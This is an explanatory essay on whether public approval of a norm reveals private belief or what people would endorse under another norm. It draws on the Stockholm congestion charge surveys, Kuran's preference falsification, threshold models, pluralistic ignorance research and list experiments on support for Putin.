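# Does endorsing a norm predict what people would endorse under a different norm? Public endorsement, private belief and adaptive preferences

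## What does it mean to endorse a norm, publicly, privately or under a different norm?

To endorse a norm is to think that the people it covers ought to follow it. Governments, social scientists and, more recently, developers who train AI systems on human judgements all treat widespread endorsement as evidence of what a population values. That evidence usually comes only from people who live under the norm, and nobody can poll the same population as it would have been under a different one. Their stated approval may reflect private conviction, pressure, or a conviction produced by years of living under the norm, and the percentage who approve doesn't show which.

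In January 2006, Stockholm began charging motorists for driving into or out of the city centre. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys, taken between 2004 and 2011, that asked residents how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. Excluding those who did not know, 43% would have voted yes in 2004 and 34% in 2005, just before the charge began. Support rose to 53% four months into the scheme, 65% at the end of 2007 and 68% in 2011. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) reports slightly different figures for the same period, from 36% right before the start to over 70% in 2011.

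A resident who said no in 2005 was judging an untried toll in a city where driving was free. Her answer was a poor guide to what her neighbours, and quite possibly she herself, would say two years later. Eliasson found that beliefs about the toll's effect on congestion changed far too little to explain the rise in support. Support grew even among people who thought the toll had no effect.

### Following a norm and approving of it

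A toll is a legal rule, but most of the theory concerns informal rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* takes norms to be a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. On a somewhat narrower definition, a norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and approve or enforce. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, what people believe others in the group do, from injunctive norms, what people believe others in the group approve or disapprove of. The two can differ, since someone may believe that most people drop litter and also that most people disapprove of it.

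Among philosophers' accounts, later work relies most on Cristina Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006). It defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough members know that the rule applies to a given kind of situation and prefer to follow it provided that they believe enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and enough others think they ought to (a normative expectation). For some people, there must also be a possibility of punishment or reward. A person's preference is conditional in this sense if she would no longer want to follow the rule were she to believe that others did not follow it or did not expect her to.

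People can be unaware that their commitment to a norm depends on whether others follow it. Bicchieri imagines asking a man who tells the truth more or less automatically whether he would still do so in a world where everyone lies. He may well answer that it would be stupid to, and only then realize that his honesty depended on other people's.

Bicchieri contrasts this with moral conviction, which demands, at least in principle, an unconditional commitment. Someone who thinks killing is wrong does not think so because her neighbours refrain from it, and she would have no reason to start if they did. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, doubt that there are enough such commitments to interest a social scientist. They argue that a person who announced a moral rule that nobody else endorsed, such as never signing documents in green ink, would seem not to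 understand what morality is. The example suggests that moral norms are shared, but it does not show that unconditional commitments are rare, since a whole society can share a norm without anyone holding it because the others do. A footnote of Bicchieri's own gives a stronger reason for doubt. In a community where murder was a daily and accepted event, she writes, a newcomer would probably resist at first, then react, and finally join in, with complacency in time replacing remorse. If she is right, a conviction is unconditional only within some range of circumstances, and nobody knows in advance how wide that range is.

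Bicchieri also puts conditional preference into the language of game theory, and the formal version brings out something that is easy to miss. In a prisoner's dilemma each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Write a player's own move first, so that CD is the outcome in which she cooperates and her partner defects. A narrowly selfish player ranks the outcomes

DC > CC > DD > CD

and defects whatever the partner does. A player who follows a cooperative norm ranks them

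CC > DD > DC > CD

If two players each do best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable outcomes. The same two players, with the same dispositions, could settle into either.

Yet in both worlds these players rank CC above DD. Even in the world where everyone defects, they may say they would like everybody to follow a rule of cooperation. Their endorsement need not depend on what others do, even though their compliance does. A conditional preference for conforming, in Bicchieri's sense, is therefore not enough to show whether approval would survive a change of norm.

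People may also follow a norm they don't privately endorse. In Bicchieri's example, many women who wear the veil may dislike it and may not think anyone ought to wear it, but they will all comply if each believes the others expect her to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes a personal normative belief (people ought to do this) from a normative expectation (others believe people ought to do this), and observes that often only the latter affects behaviour. In such cases, it would be a mistake to infer the belief from the behaviour.

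Pollsters and their readers can confuse willingness to pay a charge with approval of it. In June 2026 a Boston Globe/Suffolk University poll asked 500 Massachusetts voters whether they would be willing to pay to drive downtown if there were less traffic, and 69% said no. The Globe's reporter called the result a blow to the idea of a toll. Streetsblog Massachusetts' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026) objected that the question was about the respondents' own driving, and that many people who already take the train would answer no whatever they thought of the policy. The outlet plainly favours such tolls, but the objection is sound, because people can approve of a toll they would not be willing to pay themselves.

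### Four quantities

Suppose now that we do have a question about approval. Take one practice as the thing people judge, and let the norm in force vary. N is the norm that requires the practice and N′ is the alternative. Public endorsement is approval that a person expresses where others can observe or infer it. Private endorsement is approval that she holds and would express if no one could learn of it. That gives four shares of the population:

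- P(N), the share who publicly endorse the practice while N is in force;
- V(N), the share who privately endorse it while N is in force;
- P(N′), the share who would publicly endorse *the same practice* if N′ were in force;
- V(N′), the share who would privately endorse it if N′ were in force.

The letter in brackets names the norm people live under, and the thing they judge stays fixed throughout. For a population living under N, the two N′ figures are its counterfactual endorsement. The four are related by an identity:

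P(N) − P(N′) = [P(N) − V(N)] + [V(N) − V(N′)] + [V(N′) − P(N′)]

The equation is true by arithmetic, since the V terms cancel, and it is useful as bookkeeping. The left side is the change in public approval. The first bracket on the right is the public-private gap under N, which is positive when more people profess approval than feel it. The second is the private shift, the change in private endorsement that the change of norm causes. The third is the approval of the practice that people would feel but not express under N′.

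The four societies below are invented to show how much we can't learn from a single poll. Their figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Invented society | P(N) | V(N) | V(N′) | P(N′) | Gap under N | Private shift | Approval hidden under N′ | Public swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 80 | 55 | 40 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 65 |
| Pressure only | 80 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 35 | 0 | 30 | 65 |
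| Conviction only | 80 | 80 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Settled | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the mixed society, public approval differs by 65 points between the two norms (25 + 15 + 25), and only the middle 15 points are a change in what people privately think. In the pressure-only society, nobody's private view need differ. The same 45% favour the practice under either norm, but the norm changes who finds it prudent to say so. A pollster who took public answers at face value while N was in force would record 80% approval in all four societies. Even after seeing the norm change, the pollster could not tell the first three apart, because public approval falls from 80% to 15% in each.

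The shares are also net figures. A 25-point gap may mean that 25% of people feign approval, or that 30% feign approval and 5% feign disapproval. The private shift can likewise be the net result of conversions in both directions.

In the row for Stockholm, the practice being judged is the toll. The city held its referendum in September 2006, some weeks after the toll was switched off, and 53% of valid votes were for keeping it, the same share as in the April survey. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey covered the whole county and the referendum only the city, but they give no sign that respondents had hidden their views from interviewers. There was no such ballot before the toll began, so the earlier survey answers can't be checked in the same way. Still, unless many residents were hiding their support for the toll in 2005, most of the swing was a change in private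 opinion.

Even so, a poll taken before a change only approximates V(N′). Support in Stockholm fell by nine points between the 2004 and 2005 surveys, though the city had no toll in either year, so the baseline depends on the year one picks. Approval also changes while a toll is in place. According to *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, an OECD working paper, support in Stockholm and Gothenburg rose after introduction and then fell slightly after the authorities revised the systems.

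### Meaning it, and still meaning it

Comparing P(N) with V(N) shows whether people mean what they say. Whether they would still mean it under another norm depends on how V(N) compares with V(N′), and an honest answer to a pollster does not settle that. Everyone in the conviction-only society is sincere, but this does not help predict what they would think under N′. A secret ballot can narrow the gap between measured public endorsement and private belief, but it still samples people whom the existing norm has shaped.

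The two questions have separate literatures. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a preference other than one's own because of perceived social pressure, so his work concerns whether people are sincere. Philosophers write about adaptive preferences, which people form in response to limited options, usually by wanting less of what is out of reach. These philosophers mostly have sincere people in mind.

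Eliasson's surveys suggest that people don't reliably report how their views have changed. Counting the undecided, intended yes votes rose by 19 points between 2005 and 2006, but in 2007 only 13% of respondents said that they had become more positive during 2006. If people misremember the opinion they held under the old rule, their guesses about an opinion they have never held may also be wrong.

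A private shift need not mean that anyone's deeper values have changed, either. Bicchieri holds that fairness norms are valuable only for regulating how a society shares things out, and that this value depends on most people following them. Someone who agrees with her may approve of equal division where it is the custom and see little point in it elsewhere. She would look like a convert in the table, even though she has held the same view throughout, that people should follow the fair rule that others follow.

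### How private is a private view?

The quantity V rests on the assumption that there is a private answer behind each public one. Ross and Wang regard this as a modelling idealisation. People who hide an opinion from society at large usually still share it with family, friends or strangers in a closed internet forum. So what we call a private preference is the one a person expresses to a more trusted audience, and she may have several such audiences and say slightly different things to each.

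Some people may have no private view to conceal. Ross and Wang give the example of an American college student who drinks heavily because she supposes that everyone does. They argue that there need not be any fact about whether she thinks that she or others *ought* to drink like this, since she has never had to form a view. They conjecture that such cases are at least as common as preference falsification. Their argument rests on Daniel Dennett's theory that beliefs and preferences are descriptions we use to make sense of behaviour, rather than inner states to be discovered. A reader who prefers to think of them as inner states can still treat V as a literal quantity, but will have to allow that some people lack the relevant state.

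Eliasson draws a similar conclusion from social psychology. When people have no developed attitude on a new issue, they tend to borrow one from an issue that seems similar. Those who associated the Stockholm charge with taxes disliked it, and those who associated it with the environment were more inclined to like it, which is why the two camps fought over whether to call it a "car toll" or an "environmental charge". He admits that this interpretation is partly speculative. If it is right, some of the private opposition in 2005 was a view about taxation that people had temporarily applied to the charge.

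The share of people without a view also changes. In the Stockholm surveys it was 10% just before the toll, 8% in the spring of the trial, when the argument was at its height, and 19% in 2007, when the argument was over. Excluding these people, support rose by 34 points between 2005 and 2011. Including them, it rose by 27 points, from 30% to 57%.

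## Why do people publicly endorse norms they privately reject?

In some countries, people endorse norms they privately reject because they fear the police, but people also feign approval of norms that no government enforces. Timur Kuran proposed an explanation in a 1987 article, "Chameleon voters and public choice", and developed it in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He argues that much of the pressure comes from other citizens, and that some of the people applying it privately reject the norm too, so a norm can survive even when hardly anyone likes it.

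Preference falsification means misrepresenting what one wants, so it is narrower than lying and differs from staying silent. A doctor who keeps bad news from a dying patient deceives him, but not about her own preferences. Someone who changes the subject when politics comes up is censoring herself, but she falsifies her preferences only if she pretends to hold a view she doesn't.

### Three payoffs and a threshold

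In Kuran's theory, as Ross and Wang describe it, a person deciding what to say in public weighs three kinds of utility. Intrinsic utility is what she gains or loses from the norm itself, regardless of what others think of her. Reputational utility is the net benefit of other people's reactions to the opinion she expresses. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what she thinks. Pretending deprives her of that satisfaction, and Kuran holds that the loss grows with the size of the pretence, so a radical finds it harder than a moderate to feign contentment with the status quo.

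Intrinsic utility drops out of the decision. One person's remarks will hardly affect which norm prevails in a country of millions, so she will live under the same norm whatever she says. That leaves a trade-off between reputation and sincerity. Take a woman who privately wants a norm reformed. Let e be the value to her of saying so, let S be the share of the population that already supports reform publicly, and let r(S) be the net damage to her reputation if she joins them. She speaks up when

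e ≥ r(S)

Members of each camp reward their own side and punish the other, so the damage shrinks as the reformers' camp grows. Her threshold is the smallest S at which the inequality holds. If r(S) = 10 − 20S and e = 4, she will speak once 30% of the population has done so. A neighbour who has the same opinion of the norm but values sincerity twice as much (e = 8) will speak once 10% have. What people say in public therefore depends on how much they value sincerity and how many others have already spoken, as well as on what they believe.

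A level of public support for reform is an equilibrium if everyone whose threshold it meets speaks up and nobody else does. The same population can have more than one equilibrium.

### Ten people

The sociologist Mark Granovetter used small examples to show how much one person's threshold for joining in can affect what a group does. In a similar example, ten people all privately dislike a norm. Each professes approval until enough of the others are dissenting openly, then joins them. The number required is that person's threshold.

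| Change | Thresholds | Open dissenters in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| One person's threshold falls from 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Every threshold above 2 falls to 2 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |

With the original thresholds, the person at 0 dissents, but everyone else needs to see at least two dissenters first, so no one joins. Now suppose one of the two people at 2 has a threshold of 1 instead. She joins the first dissenter, the two of them bring in the remaining person at 2, those three bring in the person at 3, and so on until all ten dissent. The change lowers the average threshold only from 4.6 to 4.5.

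In the last row, by comparison, seven people have lost most of their fear and the average has dropped to 1.8. Nobody joins the dissenter, and a pollster who asks openly will still find 90% approval. Yet a single voice could reverse this group, like the original one. If a stranger came to town and started complaining, all ten would end up complaining too. Nobody's private opinion of the norm changes in any of these cases.

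### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kuran published a version of this argument in April 1989, using the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution as his cases. The Berlin Wall fell that November, and he then applied the theory to Eastern Europe. Millions of people who disliked their communist governments had supported them in public. Some even vilified dissidents they privately admired, to prove their loyalty. Because so many people complied, the governments looked invincible to their own citizens and to foreign observers, and opposition seemed pointless. Once enough people lost their fear, each new protester reduced the risk for the next, and one regime after another collapsed.

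On this theory, nobody could have forecast the date, because a forecaster would need to know people's thresholds, and people who are pretending have good reason to hide them. Kuran says that a theory that accurately predicted revolutions, including their timing, would refute his claim. That test is rather easy to pass, because although nobody has built such a theory, this would also be true if revolutions were unpredictable for reasons unrelated to pretence.

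Testimony given after a regime falls is no more reliable, because people who had been content with the regime have an incentive to say they secretly opposed it all along. Kuran makes this point himself. Interviews from 1990 may therefore exaggerate how much private opposition there was in 1988.

The main evidence for his account is the speed of the change. Ross and Wang explain that if millions of people reverse their stated views within months, many of them had probably been hiding their real ones. They apply the same inference to the decline of lunchtime drinking in business and the rapid growth of support for same-sex marriage. Speed is only suggestive, because private opinion can also change fast, as it seems to have done over the Stockholm toll. To tell whether people revealed hidden views or changed their minds, we need a measure of private opinion from before the reversal, which is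 hard to get under a repressive government.

### How pretence can turn into belief

People need supporting arguments to fake an opinion convincingly. Someone who privately favours free trade but wants to pass for a supporter of import quotas has to repeat the case for quotas and keep the objections to herself. Kuran calls this knowledge falsification, which means misrepresenting what one knows because of social pressure. It harms other people, since most of us learn about trade policy from what others tell us.

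Kuran argues that people eventually forget objections that nobody voices. If an older generation dislikes an institution but keeps quiet, its children hear only the approved arguments. Unless their own experience turns them against the institution, they have no reason to doubt it, and they support it sincerely. According to Ross and Wang, Kuran also argues that people can shift their private preferences within their own lifetimes toward the ones they keep professing, which relieves the discomfort of the mismatch.

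Either way, the public-private gap closes because private beliefs change to match public endorsement. The hypothetical pressure-only society could become the conviction-only one while a pollster recorded 80% approval throughout. A secret ballot would reveal pretence in the first generation and sincere support in the third.

Kuran thinks this is more likely where people get their information second-hand than where they can judge from experience, and more likely in closed societies than in open ones. It is also more likely where dissent has disappeared than where a few people keep the alternatives in view. Golman (2020), in *Acceptable Discourse*, reaches a related conclusion with a formal model, in which motivated reasoning and persuasion allow norms about what one may say to influence what people privately think. A model can show that the process is coherent, but it is harder to show that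 it took place in a given society, because that requires records of private opinion and the people involved avoided leaving them.

### Being wrong about other people

Writers often confuse preference falsification, which concerns what a person says, with pluralistic ignorance, which concerns what she believes about everyone else. Ross and Wang cite a review in which the psychologists Tankard and Paluck define pluralistic ignorance as complying with a norm one privately rejects. That definition is closer to Kuran's concept of preference falsification.

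Hiding one's own view and misjudging other people's views can each occur without the other. Two neighbours who know they both detest the government may still praise it in the street because an informer might be listening. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) cites earlier research finding that in 1968 most White Americans greatly overestimated how many other Whites supported racial segregation. Someone could make that mistake while being candid about her own view.

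Ross and Wang want to keep the concepts separate because they imply different kinds of change. A norm can collapse overnight when people are hiding their opinions, but change tends to be slow when they are only misinformed about others, as one person after another gets better information. Their examples include women from rural China who think of divorce as rare and exotic, move to a city, find that it is common, and begin to consider leaving unhappy marriages.

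Ross and Wang's distinction also exposes a tension between Kuran and Bicchieri. Bicchieri holds that efforts to correct pluralistic ignorance depend on people privately rejecting the norm they wrongly believe others support, which implies that these people have been falsifying their preferences, although she does not use the term. Ross and Wang reply that people can be wrong about others without suppressing an opinion of their own. They combine the two theories by returning to the idea that a person may have several audiences. A falsifier knowingly says opposite things to different groups, whereas someone in mere pluralistic ignorance has a poor sample of a single group. They apply this to a Gambian mother who comes to oppose genital cutting and so has moved from a local set of expectations to a wider one. If she then voices her opposition among her traditional relatives, she makes it easier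 for others there to stop pretending.

Misperception can arise even where everyone is honest. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, simulate populations choosing between an old norm and a new one. Each simulated person takes an action x: she supports the new norm publicly (x = 1), supports the old one (x = −1) or keeps quiet (x = 0). She also has a private attitude y and a belief ỹ about the average attitude of others, both between −1 and 1. She picks the action that maximizes

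u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

where b is the benefit of the new norm, c is the cost of expressing any view, and k₁ and k₂ are the weights she gives to her own attitude and to what she thinks others think. The k₁ term does roughly the work of Kuran's expressive utility and the k₂ term that of reputational utility. Unlike in most earlier models, attitudes and beliefs then change. The belief about others becomes

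ỹ′ = ỹ + α₂(y − ỹ) + β₂(x̄ − ỹ) + γ₂b

She moves her estimate partly toward her own attitude, because people assume that others resemble them, and partly toward x̄, the average behaviour she observes among those who take a side. Through the last term, the benefit of the new norm directly affects her estimate.

Suppose three-quarters of those who take a side still support the old norm, so that x̄ = −0.5. A woman also estimates the average attitude at −0.5, but she has just come to support the new norm, with y = 0.5. If α₂ and β₂ are both 0.1, and we ignore the benefit term, her estimate rises only to −0.4. Even if she tells everyone that she has changed her mind, average behaviour and beliefs about it hardly move while only a few people have changed. The population then underestimates support for the new norm even though nobody has hidden their views.

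In the simulations, this misperception rises, peaks and fades, while preference falsification only declines. In "tight" societies, where norms are strict and dissent is penalized, the misperception builds slowly and lasts. In "loose" societies it peaks earlier and higher, then soon fades. A norm can outlive its usefulness in both, sustained by conformity in tight societies and by sincere conviction in loose ones, so similar public support may accompany quite different private opinions.

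Gavrilets and colleagues chose the parameters for tightness on theoretical grounds and did not calibrate them to data. The model's time scale is also very flexible. They estimate that 500 steps might represent 50 to 100 days for recycling and 10 to 40 years for abortion. They suggest that this may explain a 55-country study in which people in looser countries were more mistaken about one another's climate attitudes, since the survey may have taken place when those countries were near their peak. That is possible, but with such a flexible time scale the model could also have accommodated the opposite finding, and they accept that researchers would have to follow the same societies over time. The disappearance of falsification in the long run does not independently support Kuran either, because the model assumes that pretence turns into belief. Its equation for attitudes moves each person's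 private view toward her own behaviour at every step.

### What people do when others may see

Random assignment lets an experiment keep private views the same on average while varying only whether others can see people's choices. Bursztyn and colleagues did this in 2018 with 1,600 people from metropolitan Pittsburgh. They told half the participants that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, and the other half that Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city. Both statements were true. The researchers then offered each participant a dollar to authorize a donation to an organization that seeks to reduce immigration and whose founder had called for a clear "European-American majority". The donation cost participants nothing. They promised anonymity to half of each group. The rest read a notice suggesting that their names might appear beside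 their decisions on a website open to other local participants.

| Participants learned that | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

An audience reduced donations by ten points after the news about Clinton but made no significant difference after the news about Trump. The Trump news also raised participants' average estimate of the share of local voters who would agree with the founder's statement, from 42.6% to 50.1%.

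If we treat refusing the donation as a rough sign of endorsing the norm against xenophobia, the figures fit the identity for public and private endorsement. Public endorsement fell from 80% to 67%, and almost all of that change was in what people would do where others might see. Of the 13 points, 10 were the gap between public and private endorsement under the stronger norm, 1 was a shift in private endorsement (well within chance), and 2 were private endorsement that people hid under the weaker norm (also within chance).

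The private column shows that one sentence about an election did not change anonymous decisions a few minutes later. It doesn't show what years of hearing such views in public would do, and Bursztyn and colleagues think that more exposure might eventually change private opinion. Some people may have taken the dollar out of indifference, so the 30% figure doesn't measure how many were xenophobic. Since every participant heard about one winner or the other, we can't tell from the Pittsburgh results alone whether Trump's victory removed a stigma or Clinton's created one. An earlier online experiment by the same researchers, in the weeks around the 2016 election, supports the first explanation. Participants who had heard nothing about Trump's rising popularity were less willing to donate when observed than when unobserved, and the difference disappeared after he won.

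To examine how an audience interprets such behaviour, they also asked 1,830 self-identified Democrats to divide $2 with someone who had made the donation. The Democrats gave similar amounts to people who had donated in an area Clinton won, whether privately or publicly, and to people who had donated privately in an area Trump won. They gave significantly more to people who had donated publicly where Trump won. Bursztyn and colleagues explain this by arguing that a public act is weaker evidence of belief where the act is popular. Suppose that 50 people in 100 hold a view. If only they express it, every expression is sincere. If 20 of the others join in to please the majority, the chance that a given speaker means it falls to 50/70, or about 71%. The Democrats seem to have allowed for this kind of conformity, and readers of opinion polls could do the same.

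### Softening a view, or keeping it quiet

Kuran's falsifier chooses between two public positions, but people can also moderate what they say or say nothing. Morales and Samahita (2023), in *Can Social Pressure Stifle Free Speech?*, model both responses. Put a person's private opinion o and the norm n on a scale from 0 to 1, and let α be her discomfort at being insincere and β the cost of disapproval. If she speaks, her best public stance is

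s = (αo + βn) / (α + β)

Suppose a person's private opinion is 0.8, the norm is 0.2, and she gives equal weight to avoiding disapproval and avoiding insincerity. She will say 0.5. If disapproval weighs three times as much as insincerity, she will say 0.35. She will stay silent if the disapproval and insincerity involved in even this moderated statement outweigh the benefit of speaking.

*Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments, run in 2021 and 2023, with a total of 3,152 Americans. Participants rated their agreement with two statements, that trans women should be allowed to compete in women's sports and that many people nowadays are too sensitive about race. The researchers then asked permission to publish each answer on Twitter under the participant's name. Only 24% were willing. The share was about 40% among people with strongly liberal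 answers. People with conservative views were less willing, even though those views were more common in the sample.

Participants who knew while answering that their answers might be published stated views further to the left, by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly a third of a step on the seven-point scale they used. This difference is statistically significant only when the analysis controls for participants' characteristics. Reading about people who had lost their jobs over social media posts had no significant effect on willingness to publish. But participants who read that 60% or 67% of an earlier group had agreed to publish were about five points more willing than those who read that 13% or 7% had, even though they were not told which opinions the earlier group held. Among people who had also read about the job losses, this effect was not distinguishable from zero.

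People respond to having company as a threshold model would predict, but the effects are small compared with how often people complain of having to censor themselves. Morales and Samahita cite a Cato survey in which 62% of Americans agreed that the political climate kept them from saying things they believe. In the 2023 version of the paper, they also studied actual Twitter users who had received hostile replies to posts about race or gender, and found no significant change in their behaviour over the following days.

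Their measure of private belief is also imperfect, because participants who did not know about publication were still giving their answers to researchers. Some participants refused to publish for reasons other than fear. Moderates were the least willing of all, and they often wrote that the issues did not matter much to them. But an outsider who read only the published answers would have thought the group more liberal than it was, even if everyone who published was honest.

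### Punishing others for what one privately does

People who publicly endorse a norm they privately reject sometimes also punish those who refuse to endorse it. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) begin with Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, in which citizens who fear seeming stupid or unfit for office admire a robe that does not exist. They also quote Arthur Miller's observation that in witch trials, the best proof of a sincere confession was naming others one had seen with the Devil.

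Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, offer a general explanation. Peer pressure readily explains why people comply with a norm they dislike, but it is harder to explain why they would impose it on others. The paper argues that people who merely comply leave others unsure whether they mean it, and that they can remove the doubt by condemning someone who deviates. Laboratory experiments showed this behaviour in a wine tasting and in the evaluation of an academic text. As Kim and Zuckerman Sivan summarize the argument in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, audiences think enforcers are more sincere than bystanders, although enforcers are more likely to have broken the norm in private.

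If that is right, even a person's readiness to punish is poor evidence of private endorsement. False enforcement also creates some of the reputational pressure that Kuran's theory depends on, because it makes dissent riskier for everyone else, including others who are pretending. The East Europeans who denounced dissidents they admired added to this pressure. But the laboratory sessions were short, and most people don't hold strong opinions about wine or academic prose. The experiments don't show what proportion of the people who enforce a real norm are insincere, or whether someone who has punished others for years still has her original doubts.

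## How large is the gap between public and private endorsement?

People who hide their views are the least likely to disclose them to researchers, so researchers most often measure private endorsement with a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a view without any respondent revealing that she holds it. Academic studies that use this method typically find gaps of less than 10 percentage points between public and private endorsement. An American think tank used it in 2024 and reported gaps of 20 and even 30 points.

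### How a list experiment works

Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group reads a short list of uncontroversial statements, and the other reads the same list plus a sensitive statement. Each person reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should agree with the same number of uncontroversial statements on average, so the difference between their average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement.

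Suppose the short list averages 2.10 and the longer one 2.45. The estimate of private endorsement is 2.45 − 2.10 = 0.35, or 35%. If 50% agree when an interviewer asks them directly, the gap is 15 percentage points.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the standard error is √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 0.045. That gives a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 44%. If we also allow for the 3-point margin on a direct question put to another 1,000 people, the gap could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

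Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculate that a typical list experiment with 2,000 respondents has a standard error of 4.1 points, against 1.1 for a direct question. It would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise as the direct question. Direct answers can therefore give a more accurate estimate even when some respondents misreport their views. With 1,000 respondents, the list experiment is the better choice only if direct answers are off by more than about 5.6 points. Of the 264 list experiments they analysed, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

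Eric Kramon's survey of Kenyans after the 2007 elections illustrates the method. The short list had four items, such as seeing campaign posters and discussing the campaign with a chief. One group's list also included receiving money from a party or politician, and another's included voting for someone because of such money. The counts imply that about 20% received money and about 23% voted because of it. The second figure can't truly be higher than the first, since nobody can vote because of money they never received, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points. When asked directly, about as many people said they had received money as the list implied, but far fewer said it had influenced their vote. People seem to have been willing to admit taking money but not voting because of it.

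The method assumes that people count honestly and that adding a statement does not change their answers to the others. It also fails to hide the answer of someone who agrees with every statement on the longer list, or with none, because her count reveals it.

Randomised response is an alternative that uses chance to hide individual answers, though it too adds noise. In one version, each respondent rolls a die out of the interviewer's sight. She says yes if it shows six, no if it shows one, and otherwise tells the truth. If π is the share whose true answer is yes, the expected share of yes answers is 1/6 + (4/6)π, so 40% yes answers would imply that π is 35%.

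Other methods change the setting in which people answer. Researchers have given respondents secret ballots, put up screens, and played questions through headphones in random order so that the interviewer can't tell which question a person is answering. These methods don't sacrifice precision, but they hide answers mainly from interviewers and bystanders, and a government that obtained the data could often still link answers to names. The Pittsburgh donation experiment also changed the setting by varying whether participants expected anonymity.

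### Where academic studies find a gap

Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment completed by the end of 2017, and found 487 in 154 papers. They analysed 264, all of which included a direct question for comparison and covered topics on which researchers expected people to misreport.

According to social reference theory, a sensitive question leads a respondent to misreport only if she has an audience in mind, such as the interviewer, her husband, the government or herself. She must also think that this audience could learn or guess her answer, that it prefers a particular answer, and that giving a different one would have bad consequences for her or someone else. These can range from embarrassment to prison. If any of these conditions is missing, a direct question may work well. The theory also allows for people to hide an opinion in some circles and flaunt it in others.

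Ten numbers in the article's text are wrong, but its summary table is right. A later *Errata* note corrects the text. A positive number below means that more people claimed the view or behaviour when asked directly than the list experiments implied.

| Subject | Expected distortion | Direct minus list, in points | 95% interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overstated | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
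| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | Understated | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Voting in elections | Overstated | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Vote buying | Understated | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Understated | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Attitudes to gay people | Understated | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
| Attitudes to gay people | Overstated | −2 | −19 to +14 | 5 |
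| All subjects | Overstated | +12 | +8 to +15 | 68 |
| All subjects | Understated | −4 | −5 to −2 | 196 |

The results on prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who had expected people to hide it. Either respondents reported their prejudices honestly, or the lists did not make them feel safe enough to admit more. Because the intervals are wide, in most areas Blair and colleagues would rule out only average biases as large as 10 or 15 points.

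They conclude that misreporting is typically smaller than 10 points. But the experiments most relevant to the public-private gap are the 68 in which researchers expected overstatement. The average in those experiments is 12 points, and the model estimates that the middle half of the true values lies between 3 and 20. Almost a third of these experiments concern authoritarian regimes, where the people a respondent imagines hearing her answer may be able to imprison her.

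Unpublished studies may also distort the averages. Many scholars told Blair and colleagues that they had run a list experiment, "not found anything" and given up on publishing it. If such studies are common, the true gaps are smaller than the published ones.

### Putin, Castro and lists that run low

Public support for Vladimir Putin in early 2015 was seven to nine percentage points higher than one estimate of his private support. In surveys by the Levada Center, a Russian polling organization, 86% of respondents said they supported him in January and 88% in March. PONARS Eurasia's memo *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* describes a test of these results that used a list of three other Russian politicians and added Putin to it for half the respondents. A second version, which used a list of historical figures, put his support at 79% in both months.

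This list does not protect a respondent who supports none of the four politicians, because her answer of zero reveals that she does not support Putin. If she is frightened, she may answer one instead, which would make the estimate of his support too high. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2016), the journal article on the same experiments, found little evidence of this.

The researchers also tested for the opposite error, using a leader about whom Russians had no apparent reason to lie. In another memo for PONARS Eurasia, they describe adding Fidel Castro to a list of Alexander Lukashenko, Angela Merkel and Nelson Mandela. When asked directly, 60% of respondents said they supported Castro, but the list estimate was nine points lower. This gap was about as large as the one for Putin, and the researchers concluded that Putin's popularity was largely real.

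They call this effect artificial deflation. Adding a name to the list can make people more selective about the others or make them lose count. If one respondent in ten reports one fewer of the original names when the list is longer, the estimate falls by ten percentage points even though nobody is hiding anything.

The results were harder to interpret when the team used the method again between late 2020 and mid-2022. Taken at face value, the new lists implied that Putin was 10 to 20 points less popular than the polls suggested. But Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) report in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* that placebo experiments again pointed to deflation. They call the overall picture ambiguous and subtitle the article a cautionary note on using list experiments in authoritarian regimes.

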